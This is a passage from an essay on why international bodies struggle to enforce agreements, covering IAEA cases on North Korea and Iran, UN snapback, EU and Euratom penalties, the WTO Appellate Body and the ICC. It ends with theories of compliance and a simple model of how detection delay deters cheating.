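On 1 April 1993 the IAEA's Board of Governors found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council, with China and Libya voting against. On 11 May the Council adopted Resolution 825, which called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and honour its safeguards agreement. The resolution imposed no sanctions and gave no binding orders under Chapter VII of the Charter. China, which opposed sanctions, abstained. The Americans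 and South Koreans also had reason to be cautious, because North Korean artillery could reach Seoul.

North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty a day before it would have taken effect, but still did not open the two sites. In the spring of 1994 it removed about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor without letting inspectors select and measure them. The rods were the best remaining record of past plutonium production, and they contained enough plutonium for several bombs. The IAEA's Board cut off most technical aid, and North Korea left the agency in June.

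The United States considered bombing Yongbyon and then negotiated. Under a deal of October 1994, North Korea froze its reactor in return for fuel oil and a promise of two new power reactors. The deal postponed full inspection until much of the construction was complete. It collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of a secret enrichment programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Board again reported North Korea to the Council, which took no action. The Council first imposed sanctions over the nuclear programme in October 2006, after North Korea tested a bomb.

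In 1993 the inspectors detected a discrepancy from a few samples, and the Board ruled on it within weeks. As in Iraq, the process broke down at the third step, when the Council had to decide on a response. The inspectors then lost their evidence because the Council delayed.

### The Additional Protocol of 1997

In Iraq inspectors had checked the declared material correctly and missed everything else, and in North Korea they had needed a confrontation to ask about a single undeclared site. In May 1997 the IAEA's Board approved a model for a further agreement, the Additional Protocol, meant to make such questions routine. A state that accepts it has more to report and more places to open:

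- It declares its uranium mines, its research on making nuclear fuel, its production of items such as centrifuge parts, and its exports of specialised equipment.
- Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site, usually with a day's notice, or two hours if they are already there.
- They can also ask to take samples elsewhere, such as dust or soil, to look for traces of undeclared work.

The host state can limit what inspectors see to protect commercial or military secrets, as long as the inspectors can still answer their question. If the state refuses access altogether, the agency has the same remedies as before, ending with a report to the Security Council.

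The Board could not impose these duties on states that had already signed safeguards agreements, because a treaty obligation requires each state's consent. Many governments also objected to accepting more inspection while the five nuclear-weapon states could keep their military plants closed. The Additional Protocol therefore remained voluntary. More than 140 states have brought it into force, but Brazil and Egypt are among those that have not. A state that applies it only provisionally can stop, as Iran did. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and 2025 UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026), Iran signed the protocol in 2003, stopped applying it in early 2006, resumed under the 2015 nuclear deal and stopped again in February 2021.

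### Iran's first referral and the nuclear deal

Iranian exiles revealed in 2002 that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. The Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement in 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006 by 27 votes to 3, with Russia and China in favour. The Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment. When Iran did not, the Council imposed four rounds of sanctions between December 2006 and June 2010, with Russia and China voting for all of them.

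This was the Council's fullest response yet to a safeguards breach outside Iraq. American officials thought UN and other sanctions had slowed the programme, but the Congressional Research Service notes that Iran's ability to produce bomb material was still improving. Iran's heaviest losses came from American and European restrictions on its oil and banks, which went well beyond what the Council had required.

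In July 2015 Iran agreed to limit enrichment and accept closer inspection in return for relief from the sanctions. The other parties to the deal were the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, Germany and the European Union. Western governments expected that Russia or China might veto a new sanctions resolution, so they needed another way to bring the sanctions back if Iran cheated.

### How snapback reversed the veto

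The negotiators' solution, in Resolution 2231, became known as snapback. Lifted sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.

1. A participant in the deal notifies the Council of what it "believes" is significant non-performance. It does not need a finding from the IAEA or a court.
2. A 30-day countdown begins. If nobody proposes a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted within ten days, the Council's president has to do so.
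3. The Council votes. The resolution needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it.
4. If the Council has not adopted such a resolution when the 30 days end, the old sanctions apply again.

| Question | Ordinary sanctions | Snapback |
|---|---|---|
| What does the Council vote on? | Imposing sanctions | Keeping sanctions lifted |
| What happens if the vote fails? | Iran faces no new sanctions | The old sanctions return |
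| What can Russia do alone? | Veto the sanctions | Nothing, since it needs nine votes and no Western veto |
| What can Britain do alone? | Nothing, since it needs nine votes and no Russian or Chinese veto | Start the countdown and veto continued relief |

The reverse veto, which had let the United States keep sanctions on Iraq in place, could now be used to restore sanctions on Iran. Russia and China gave up less than the table suggests, because snapback could restore only measures they had already voted for, applied only to Iran, and would expire on 18 October 2025. Even so, it is the closest UN precedent for the automatic penalties some people propose for AI agreements.

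The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020, two years after President Trump had left the deal. The remaining participants and the Council's president replied that a country outside the deal could not invoke its rules. Secretary-General Guterres took no action, citing the uncertainty, and the Biden administration dropped the claim in February 2021. The supposedly automatic rule failed because other governments and UN staff did not accept that the United States had triggered it.

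### The test of August and September 2025

France, Germany and Britain triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. In their letter, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025), they accused Iran of holding more than 8,400 kg of enriched uranium, over 40 times the limit set by the 2015 nuclear deal. They had offered to extend the deal if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its most highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States.

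South Korea, as president of the Council, put forward the required resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. On 19 September, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, nine members voted against and two abstained. China and Russia then proposed a six-month extension of the deal, which failed by the same margin on 26 September. Both resolutions were five votes short of the nine they needed, so they would have failed even without the Western vetoes. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time.

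Russia, China and Iran had already declared the European letter "null and void". After the second vote Russia's deputy ambassador denied that the sanctions had returned or ever would, RFE/RL (2025) reported. At a Council meeting in March 2026, transcribed in UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation* (2026), Russia set out its legal case:

- The three European governments had broken the deal themselves by failing to deliver its economic benefits and by keeping sanctions that they should have lifted in 2023. A party that breaks an agreement cannot use its remedies.
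- They had not completed the deal's procedure for settling disputes before going to the Council.
- Resolution 2231 had therefore expired on 18 October 2025, and the Iranian nuclear issue had left the Council's agenda.

Britain and France answered that they had followed the steps in the resolution. Its wording supports them, because it requires only that a participant give notice of what it believes is a serious breach, and they were still participants, unlike the United States in 2020. Russia's point about the disputes procedure is harder to dismiss, since the procedure was part of the deal the resolution endorsed. No court has ruled on that point, but the UN Secretariat treated the sanctions as restored, as the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum* records, and put the list of sanctioned people and companies back online.

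### What has been applied since

UN sanctions again formally require every member to refuse to trade arms or missile technology with Iran and to freeze the assets of listed people and companies. Some governments comply, and the European Union restored its own sanctions within days. In the first six months after the UN sanctions returned, governments sent the Council's sanctions committee nine requests for exemptions from the asset freeze, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026). They would have had no reason to ask if they were ignoring the freeze. But in each case China and Russia wrote that they did not consider themselves bound by the sanctions.

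The committee held no meetings in those six months. It works by consensus, so China and Russia could block its report to the Council, and the dispute left it without a permanent chair. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) describes how, in April 2026, the two countries opposed an American request to update the sanctions list and rejected the candidates for the panel of experts meant to investigate violations. The Council's other members could still hold Council meetings about Iran, because a vote on the agenda is procedural and Russia cannot veto it.

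The panel's mandate had to be renewed each year by an ordinary resolution. On 17 September 2026 eleven members voted to extend it, but Russia and China vetoed the extension. The sanctions remain in force. The Associated Press's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reports that France may help set up a monitoring team outside the UN. Several governments set up such a team for North Korea after a Russian veto ended the UN's monitoring there in 2024.

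In September 2025, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research group, told RFE/RL that he would judge snapback by whether Western governments could recreate the expert panel, and by that test it failed. Snapback had removed the veto from the decision on sanctions, the third step of enforcement, but Russia and China could still obstruct the fourth step, carrying out those sanctions. Its drafters could have reduced the problem by giving the panel a permanent mandate and letting the Secretary-General appoint its members, but they could not have made Russian and Chinese customs officers stop shipments.

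### No access to the bombed sites

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined before the fighting ended twelve days later. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

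Iran has not let inspectors into any of the bombed sites since. When the IAEA was last able to make an estimate, Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent typical of weapons. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, has said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs. Inspectors should normally check such material every month. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on the eve of the attack, and inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material.

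Iran and the IAEA agreed on a procedure for resuming inspections in September 2025, but Iran renounced it in November. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran struck back at Israel and at neighbouring countries with American bases, and effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz. A ceasefire in April led to a 14-point memorandum between the United States and Iran in June. Grossi said the memorandum required access for his inspectors, but Tehran insisted that key sites would stay closed until a final deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*. No final deal followed, and by September the two countries were exchanging strikes again.

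On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. This time Russia and China voted against. They joined Iran in a statement that the referral "lacks a legal basis", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). At the Council's meeting on 27 October, Grossi asked Iran for access without further delay. A new sanctions resolution would face Russian and Chinese vetoes, and snapback cannot be used again.

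By then enforcement against Iran had broken down at the first step as well as the third and fourth. The Board could rule that Iran had broken its agreement by refusing access, but nobody at the IAEA could say where the uranium was. The United States and Israel had used far more force against Iran than the Council ever authorised, which left the inspectors knowing less than before.

### Inspection under the threat of attack

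Iran says it will fully resume its safeguards obligations when conditions allow. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) describes letters from Iran that the IAEA summarised for its members in November 2026. In them, Iran argued that talks on inspection cannot proceed while the American president publicly threatens to attack its nuclear sites. It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its programme, and asked for assurances that nobody would misuse what inspectors learned. Its ambassador had told the Board in September that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible".

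The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied at the Board's meeting on 19 November. In a joint statement quoted in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026), they accused Iran of "stonewalling" and cited Grossi's view that there was "no current technical reason" to keep inspectors out. They also warned that the agency had lost track of the highly enriched uranium for a year and a half. In the previous quarter, inspectors had visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

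Iran's worry about security is reasonable, because an accurate report on which machines and how much uranium survived would help American and Israeli planners choose their next targets. Iran can also cite the spying through UNSCOM as a precedent. The Western reply that access is technically possible does not address this worry. But Iran's safeguards agreement makes no exception for a state under threat, and Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol more than four years before the first strikes, so the bombing cannot explain all of its refusals. Keeping the uranium hidden may also invite another attack, since governments that cannot see it may assume Iran is making a bomb.

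The IAEA has suggested that inspectors return gradually. Iran wants the threats to end first, while the United States cites the nuclear programme as a reason for using force.

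## Bodies to which states did give enforcement power

Since 1951, governments have given a few international bodies the power to impose penalties, mostly over trade and industry. The European Commission, the executive body of the European Union, charges Hungary a million euros a day for breaking EU asylum law, whereas the IAEA cannot penalize Iran for keeping inspectors out. Bodies with this power are too few to prove much, but they help to show which conditions the military and nuclear plans lacked.

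### Fines on coal and steel companies

In 1951 France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg agreed to put their coal and steel industries under a nine-member High Authority. The *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951) let the Authority decide by majority and barred its members from taking instructions from any government. If two steel companies merged illegally, the High Authority could fine them, order them to separate, fine them further for each day of delay and finally organise a forced sale.

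The High Authority had no bailiffs of its own, so national officials had to enforce its fines through their own legal procedures. They could check only that the documents were genuine, and only the Community's Court of Justice could suspend enforcement. The High Authority had less power over governments. It could find a government in breach, but it needed a two-thirds majority of the member states' ministers before it could withhold money or let other members take countermeasures, though no single government had a veto.

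The stakes were considerable, because coal and steel were the basis of arms production and France and West Germany had recently been at war. But the Allies already controlled West German heavy industry, so West Germany exchanged controls imposed on it alone for rules that also applied to France. France gained secure access to German coal and a say over German steel. Britain, which had recently nationalised its coal mines, stayed out.

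In May 1952 the same six governments signed a treaty for a common European army. The French parliament rejected it in August 1954, partly because many members did not want to merge the French army into a European one or to see Germany rearm. The threat of war had also eased, since Stalin was dead and the fighting in Korea had stopped. Even so, France refused a common command over its soldiers within about three years of accepting an independent authority over its steelworks.

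The European Commission later took over the High Authority's powers. Its *Commission Decision of 16 February 1994* (1994) found that producers of steel beams had restricted competition, and fined them more than 100 million ecus, the unit that preceded the euro. The coal and steel treaty expired in 2002, but the Commission has similar powers over almost every industry. It can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaking competition law. In 2017 it fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service, and the Court of Justice upheld the fine in 2024.

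A company that wants to sell in Europe has little choice but to pay, although its home government may try to protect it. When the European Commission fined Google another €2.95 billion in September 2025, President Trump threatened the EU with trade measures.

### Hungary's million euros a day

EU governments took much longer to accept fines on themselves. The Court of Justice gained the power to impose them only in 1993, and first used it in 2000, against Greece. National bailiffs cannot collect these fines, because the EU rule that lets them collect fines from companies excludes states.

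In December 2020 the Court ruled that Hungary was illegally restricting access to asylum and sending migrants back across the border without proper procedures. Hungary did not comply, so the Commission sued again. On 13 June 2024 the Court ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million for each further day of delay.

Hungary missed the deadline to pay the €200 million that September. The Commission then began deducting the money from EU funds due to Hungary, and it didn't need Hungary's consent or a vote by other governments to do so. It had earlier deducted about €68.5 million from Poland's funds in a dispute over a coal mine.

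The daily penalty was still running in December 2026, according to Euronews' *Hungary hopeful of deal to lift EU's €1 million-a-day migration fines* (2026). After about 900 days, the total was roughly €1.1 billion. Péter Magyar, who replaced Viktor Orbán as prime minister in 2026, wants to end the penalty but keep strict border controls. In July he demanded a refund, arguing that the EU's attitude had changed as other members adopted similar border policies (Euronews' *Hungary's Magyar demands migration fine refund from EU* (2026)). The Commission insists on full compliance with the Court's rulings.

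The EU can therefore make a government pay against its will, but after two and a half years it had not made Hungary comply. The penalty costs Hungary less than 0.2 per cent of its economic output a year, and Orbán evidently thought his asylum policy was worth more than that. In the inequality *p* × *C* > *G*, *p* was close to 1, but *C* was too small.

### Euratom's ownership of nuclear material

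Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, comes closest to the nuclear authority that the American consultants proposed in 1946. The six members of the European Coal and Steel Community founded it in 1957. Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a legal officer at the European Commission, describes its powers in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026). Its inspections were introduced partly because the United States, then the largest supplier of nuclear material, wanted proof that its exports stayed in civilian use, and partly to keep West Germany from building a bomb.

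Euratom legally owns the plutonium and enriched uranium that its members produce or import for civilian use. This ownership means little in practice, because the companies that hold the material have an unlimited right to use it and Euratom does not run their plants.

Euratom's inspectors have stronger powers than the IAEA's. They can visit any place with safeguarded material at any time, without notice. If someone refuses them entry, the Commission can ask the president of the Court of Justice for a compulsory order, and the president must decide within three days. If the order is granted, national authorities must make sure the inspectors get in.

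The Commission can also punish a company that breaks the rules. The penalties, in order of severity, are:

- a warning
- the loss of financial or technical help
- up to four months under an outside administrator, whom the Commission and the national government choose together, according to the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016)
- the removal of nuclear material

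Mildenstein lists eight sanctions that the European Commission imposed between 1990 and 2006, seven of them warnings. The eighth was against Advanced Nuclear Fuels, a company in Lingen, West Germany, that sent nuclear material to its American parent company in May 1990 without first declaring the export. The Commission put the company under administration for four months, but only for its safeguards work. The company sued and lost. The Commission has never used its most severe penalty, taking away nuclear material such as plutonium, so nobody knows how a government would react to it.

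The short list may mean that companies usually obey, or that the Commission prefers not to punish them. It is weak evidence that Euratom could stop a secret weapons programme. Euratom's inspectors mainly compare a plant's records with the material on site, and they do not routinely take the environmental samples that might reveal undeclared work.

Euratom's safeguards cover civilian nuclear material in France, even though the Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts France from compulsory inspection. But they do not cover material that a country is processing for defence or keeping at a military site, so France could accept Euratom and still build its bomb.

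Other governments also worried that Western Europe was inspecting itself. *An Overview of the Evolution, Operation and Status of Nuclear Safeguards* (Persbo, Mayo and Peterson, 2005) notes that Euratom kept IAEA safeguards out of the region until 1978. The Soviet Union therefore could not check on West Germany, the country it most distrusted.

### How the World Trade Organization authorises retaliation

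The World Trade Organization (WTO), founded in 1995, relies on the injured country to carry out the penalty. A full case goes through four steps:

1. A panel of experts hears the complaint. Members adopt its report unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it, so the loser cannot block it alone.
2. The loser gets a reasonable time to change its policy.
3. If it does not, the winner can ask permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. Arbitrators can limit the retaliation to the trade harm the winner is suffering.
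4. The winner's own customs officers collect the tariffs until the loser complies or the two countries settle.

The threat of retaliation can work even against the United States. Brazil had won a case about American cotton subsidies and in 2010 was preparing about $830 million of retaliation. The United States agreed to pay $147 million a year to support Brazilian cotton growers, and Brazil held off.

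Small countries have much less power to retaliate. Antigua and Barbuda won a case over American restrictions on online gambling, but higher tariffs on American goods would mostly have hurt its own consumers. The WTO instead allowed it to suspend American copyrights and other intellectual property rights, up to a value of $21 million a year, but Antigua has not done so.

### How the United States disabled the Appellate Body

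Either side can appeal a panel's ruling to the WTO's Appellate Body, which should have seven members and needs three to hear a case. WTO members appoint them by consensus, so one government can block an appointment. The United States blocked every appointment from 2017, and in December 2019 the terms of two of the last three members ended, leaving too few to hear a case.

A government that loses before a WTO panel can now appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no one to hear the case. WTO members cannot adopt the panel's report while an appeal is pending, so the winning government never gets permission to retaliate. The United States did not have to leave the WTO or repudiate any ruling to block enforcement this way.

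On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed filling the vacancies on the Appellate Body for the 102nd time, and the United States refused again. According to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), the American delegation said the Appellate Body had invented rights and obligations that members never agreed to, and said it had identified 56 examples. Colombia replied that talks on reform were no reason to leave the posts empty. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that the General Council had also met that autumn without agreeing on any reforms.

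Some members have agreed to send appeals to arbitrators instead, but the United States has not joined them. At the same meeting, it blocked Brazil's first request for a panel on American tariffs of 25 and 12.5 per cent. A government can block a panel only once in a case, so Brazil can get its panel by asking again. But if Brazil wins, the United States can still appeal and leave the case unresolved.

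### Arrest warrants without a police force

The International Criminal Court in The Hague can try individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity committed since July 2002. Its judges can order the arrest of a serving president, but the court has no police and depends on its member states to make arrests. The United States, Russia and China are not members.

In March 2023 the Court issued a warrant for Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, over the deportation of Ukrainian children. Mongolia, a member of the Court, did not arrest him when he visited in September 2024. Mongolia lies between Russia and China and imports nearly all its fuel from Russia. The judges found that it had broken its obligations and reported it to the assembly of member states, which can do little more than criticise.

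Hungary had less to fear when Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, visited in April 2025. The Court had issued a warrant for his arrest over alleged crimes in Gaza, but Orbán welcomed him and announced that Hungary would leave the Court. That July, the judges found that Hungary had breached its duty to arrest him. Magyar's government reversed the withdrawal in 2026, and Human Rights Watch's *EU Should Build on Hungary’s Recommitment to ICC* (2026) urges the EU to build on that decision.

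Governments do make arrests when they have their own reasons to. In March 2025 Philippine police arrested the former president Rodrigo Duterte and sent him to The Hague, although the Philippines had left the Court in 2019. His family had fallen out with his successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr.

The Court also needs protection from governments that dislike its cases. In October 2026 the United States announced sanctions against it. The other six G7 countries, Denmark and the Netherlands rejected the sanctions and warned that they could seriously hamper the Court's work, according to Magyar Hírlap's *Trump ellen fordultak a G7 országok* (2026).

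### What the military and nuclear plans lacked

| Body | What is at stake | Whom it acts against | How a member can leave | Who carries out the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal and Steel Community | Fines and forced sales | Mainly companies | No exit clause, but the treaty ended after fifty years | National courts and officials |
| European Union | Fines and lost EU funds | Companies and states | Normally within two years of giving notice | National courts against companies; the Commission against states |
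| Euratom | Control of a plant or its material | Mainly companies | Under the same rules as the EU | The Commission, with national authorities |
| WTO | Export sales | States | Six months' notice | The injured state |
| International Criminal Court | A person's freedom | Individuals, including leaders | One year's notice | Member states' police |

Enforcement was strongest against companies, which have no armies and whose own governments have agreed in advance to collect the fines. A nuclear weapons programme usually belongs to the government itself, so the police who would have to force access to its sites work for the offender. The International Criminal Court has the same difficulty with a serving leader, who can stay at home or visit friendly countries.

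The EU could make Hungary pay because it already held money that Hungary was due to receive. The Security Council and the IAEA can withhold very little that would matter to a determined government. In 1994, the IAEA could cut off North Korea's technical aid, but North Korea cared more about keeping its plutonium than about the aid.

Most economic penalties are also reversible. The Commission can repay a fine if a court cancels it, and a country can lower its tariffs again. A government can therefore accept a body that sometimes rules against it. The Soviet Union could not have made the locations of its factories secret again once inspectors had seen them, and a country that disarms because it trusts an inspectorate may not survive if the inspectorate is wrong.

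The six states that founded the European bodies did not have to rely on those bodies for their survival. American troops and NATO protected them from the Soviet Union, and Euratom's controls did not cover their military material. The Article 43 forces and the Baruch Plan, by contrast, were supposed to provide security to governments that regarded one another as the main threat.

The right to leave made it easier for governments to join, but it also limits how severely a body can punish them. Britain left the EU and Euratom in 2020, at considerable economic cost. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty when it wanted nuclear weapons. In July 2026, Venezuela announced that it was leaving the International Criminal Court, which it accuses of geographical bias (Euronews, 2026).

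These conditions usually occur together, so it is impossible to tell from the cases which matters most. The French vote of 1954 suggests that governments treat armed force differently even among partners they trust with their industries. Low stakes alone are not enough, however. No WTO ruling threatened American security, yet the United States disabled the Appellate Body, and the other members could not replace its judges without American consent.

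## Why states withhold enforcement power: theories and evidence

Fear of attack cannot be the only reason governments withhold enforcement power, because the American quarrel with the WTO's Appellate Body was not about security. Political scientists and lawyers have suggested several other reasons, and they disagree about how much enforcement treaties need.

### Fear of other states

Realists see states as rivals with no government above them. *The False Promise of International Institutions* (Mearsheimer 1994) applies this view to collective security. No state can be certain what another intends, or will intend in ten years, and none can count on help if it guesses wrong, so each puts its own power first and distrusts any arrangement that might leave a rival relatively stronger. Powerful states set up international bodies to serve their own interests, and in Mearsheimer's view these bodies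 have little influence of their own.

Collective security requires each member to rely on the others for its defence and to fight for countries in which it has no stake. Governments may disagree about who the aggressor is, they hesitate to punish their friends, and each would like someone else to bear the burden. An automatic duty to fight would also take away each government's power to decide whether to go to war.

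States have the strongest reason to withhold enforcement power from a body with its own army. A force that could stop a great power could also coerce one, and no government can know who will direct it in twenty years. Gromyko feared in 1947 that some permanent members would dominate the UN's forces, and many smaller countries have since had similar fears about a standing UN army.

Ruggie (1995) replied that American leaders after the Second World War wanted more than a favourable balance of power. They had aims for the UN, NATO and European unification, and pursued them despite opposition from realists. But the same leaders insisted on a veto, so a great power that wants strong institutions will not necessarily submit to them.

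Realists have more difficulty explaining why France put its steelworks under the same independent authority as West Germany's only six years after the Second World War. They can answer that American troops protected both countries. The end of the Appellate Body fits Mearsheimer's view that powerful states use institutions only while it suits them, though fear of attack does not explain it.

### What a government gives up

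A government may refuse to delegate power even to a body that could never endanger it. *The Concept of Legalization*, by Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, separates three features of an international agreement: how firmly it binds states, how precise its rules are, and how far states let a third party apply those rules. An agreement can be strong in one respect and weak in another. Article 16 of the League Covenant bound members and listed the ties they had to cut with an aggressor, but each member came to decide for itself whether anyone had broken the Covenant.

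Two of these scholars, Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, argued in 2000 that delegation can carry especially high sovereignty costs. A sovereignty cost is what a state loses when an outside body can decide matters the state used to decide itself. The loss may be as small as an unwelcome ruling on a tariff. It is larger when a government loses control of a whole field of policy, and largest when outsiders come between a government and its citizens or territory, as the foreign managers of uranium mines would have done under the Acheson-Lilienthal plan.

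These drawbacks are also hard to foresee, because a government accepting a rule can't know how judges will interpret it twenty years later. The United States, for example, has complained that WTO judges invented obligations.

Explaining a government's refusal by a high sovereignty cost is circular if the analyst infers that cost from the refusal itself. The French decisions of the 1950s provide better evidence, because France accepted outside control of its steel industry but not of its army.

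*Delegation and Agency in International Organizations* (2006), edited by Darren Hawkins, David Lake and colleagues, compares states with shareholders who hire a manager. States delegate to international bodies to gain expertise they lack, settle disputes or make their promises more believable. But a body may neglect its work or pursue its own aims, so states give it narrow instructions, demand reports, choose its senior staff and control its budget.

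These controls are a particular problem for an enforcer, which is useful only if it can act against the wishes of some members. WTO members appoint judges by consensus, which protects each of them from a hostile court but also allowed one of them to close it by blocking appointments. The *troika* that the Soviet Union demanded at the head of a UN force would have made an army just as easy to block.

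### Whether treaties need much enforcement

Abram Chayes, who argued the American case on UN expenses in 1962, came to believe that lawyers and political scientists worried too much about punishment. *On Compliance* (1993), which he wrote with Antonia Handler Chayes, argues that governments seldom break treaties on purpose.

Some scholars give three reasons to expect states to comply with treaties. First, officials do not have time to recalculate the costs and benefits of every obligation, so ministries follow the rule unless something important changes. Second, governments help write the treaties they sign and can refuse any that go against their interests. Third, most officials feel some duty to obey the law.

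When a government does fall short, Chayes and Chayes look for other causes before they suspect bad faith. The treaty may be ambiguous. In their view, nearly all US accusations that the Soviet Union had violated arms treaties were open to argument, except the one about a radar station at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The government may lack the money or trained staff to do what it promised, or the treaty may demand social and economic changes that take years. They argue that sanctions are expensive, hard to organise and of doubtful use against any of these problems, and that clearer rules, technical help and openness about each country's actions should work better.

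Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can measure how often states comply in general. They ask how one would count Iraq, which invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey and Jordan. They therefore treat states' tendency to comply as a useful assumption rather than a finding.

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that compliance with treaties is high but doubt that this shows enforcement is unnecessary. They argue that governments may keep their treaties without enforcement because they sign only treaties that ask little of them. They compare this to a school board member who finds that orchestras with fewer rehearsals play just as accurately and decides that rehearsals are useless, unaware that the orchestras have switched to easier music.

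Downs and colleagues measure the "depth" of a treaty by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model of a trade agreement, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent, and each gains by cheating while the other complies. If they agree to cut tariffs by 5 per cent, the threat of suspending the agreement for two periods is enough to deter cheating. Larger cuts make cheating more tempting, so the punishment has to last longer. The countries can sustain a cut of at most about 37 per cent, and only if any violation ends the agreement permanently.

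The historical evidence mostly supports the view that deeper commitments need stronger enforcement. SALT II, a nuclear arms agreement the superpowers signed in 1979, allowed the number of weapons to rise by 50 to 70 per cent. Where governments made deeper commitments, as in the trade deal that created the WTO, they usually strengthened enforcement too. From 1954 to 1978 governments limited oil discharges from tankers at sea, but actual discharges were three to thirty times the limit. New rules then required separate tanks for ballast water, and ports could detain ships without the right certificate, which cost an owner about $20,000 a day. Almost all owners complied. But a missing tank is much easier to detect than a discharge in mid-ocean, so the case does not show how much of the improvement came from the penalty.

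Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist, examined a random sample of 234 agreements from the UN's treaty collection, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. Only about half set out how members should settle disputes. A minority specify punishments, while more include monitoring clauses. Punishment clauses are more likely where members have a strong incentive to cheat, as Downs and colleagues would expect. These figures are an imperfect measure of enforcement because states can retaliate without a clause and may fail to act on one, even one as strict as the League's Article 16.

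The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is the hardest case for Downs and colleagues to explain. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of missiles under it, though it had no provision for punishment. Downs and colleagues suggest that the Soviet system was changing so much that the cuts may have been less of a sacrifice than they seemed. Similar reasoning could explain away almost any deep treaty. A simpler explanation is that each superpower could have punished a violation itself by building missiles again.

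### How quick detection can replace a central enforcer

Suppose Varland and an equally strong neighbour promise each other not to make nerve agent. Each gets a benefit of 3 a year while both keep the promise. A country that cheats while the other complies gets 5. Once the victim discovers the breach, the agreement collapses for good, both countries arm, and each gets 1 a year.

Let *d* be the discount factor, the value today of one unit of benefit a year from now. A patient government has a *d* close to 1, while one that expects to lose power next month has a *d* close to 0. If Varland keeps its promise for ever, the total value today is

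3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3 / (1 − *d*).

If it cheats and nobody notices for *k* years, it gets 5 in each of those years and 1 in every later year. The total is

[5(1 − *dᵏ*) + *dᵏ*] / (1 − *d*).

Keeping the promise is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4*dᵏ*, which simplifies to *dᵏ* ≥ 0.5.

For honesty to be worth at least as much as cheating, *d* has to be at least 0.5 if the neighbour finds out after one year, and at least 0.84 if it takes four. A government with a *d* of 0.8 would therefore be honest in the first case and cheat in the second. Honesty is worth 15 to it, while cheating is worth 9 if the neighbour finds out after one year and 16.8 if it takes four.

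A central enforcer could use a fine to deter breaches that take four years to find. Because the fine would come late, it would have to be about 4.4, nearly a year's gains from successful cheating. But the two countries could deter breaches without an enforcer if they found them in three years, because 0.8³ is 0.512, just above the threshold. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derives a similar condition for a delay of any length, which gives the same threshold for these payoffs.

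The partial test ban of 1963 worked without an international enforcer because each superpower could answer a violation by resuming its own tests. From the early 1960s, satellites let each side monitor the other's missile silos, which helped make possible the first agreement limiting long-range missiles, in 1972.

Quick detection is no longer enough if the breach itself weakens the victim. Suppose the nerve agent lets Varland intimidate its neighbour even after discovery, so that Varland gets more than 1 a year once the agreement has collapsed.

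| Varland's yearly payoff after discovery | Lowest *d* that deters cheating, discovery after one year | Lowest *d*, discovery after four years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 4 | None | None |

In the last row, Varland is better off after a successful breach than under the agreement, so even the most patient government would cheat. Fearon makes this point about civil wars, where a faction that seizes the state can destroy the opponents who were supposed to hold it to a peace settlement. In such cases, either others must discover the breach before it succeeds, or someone the cheater has not weakened must be ready to act. The American consultants of 1946 tried to secure both, with a year's warning of a breach and a "strategic balance" of atomic plants.

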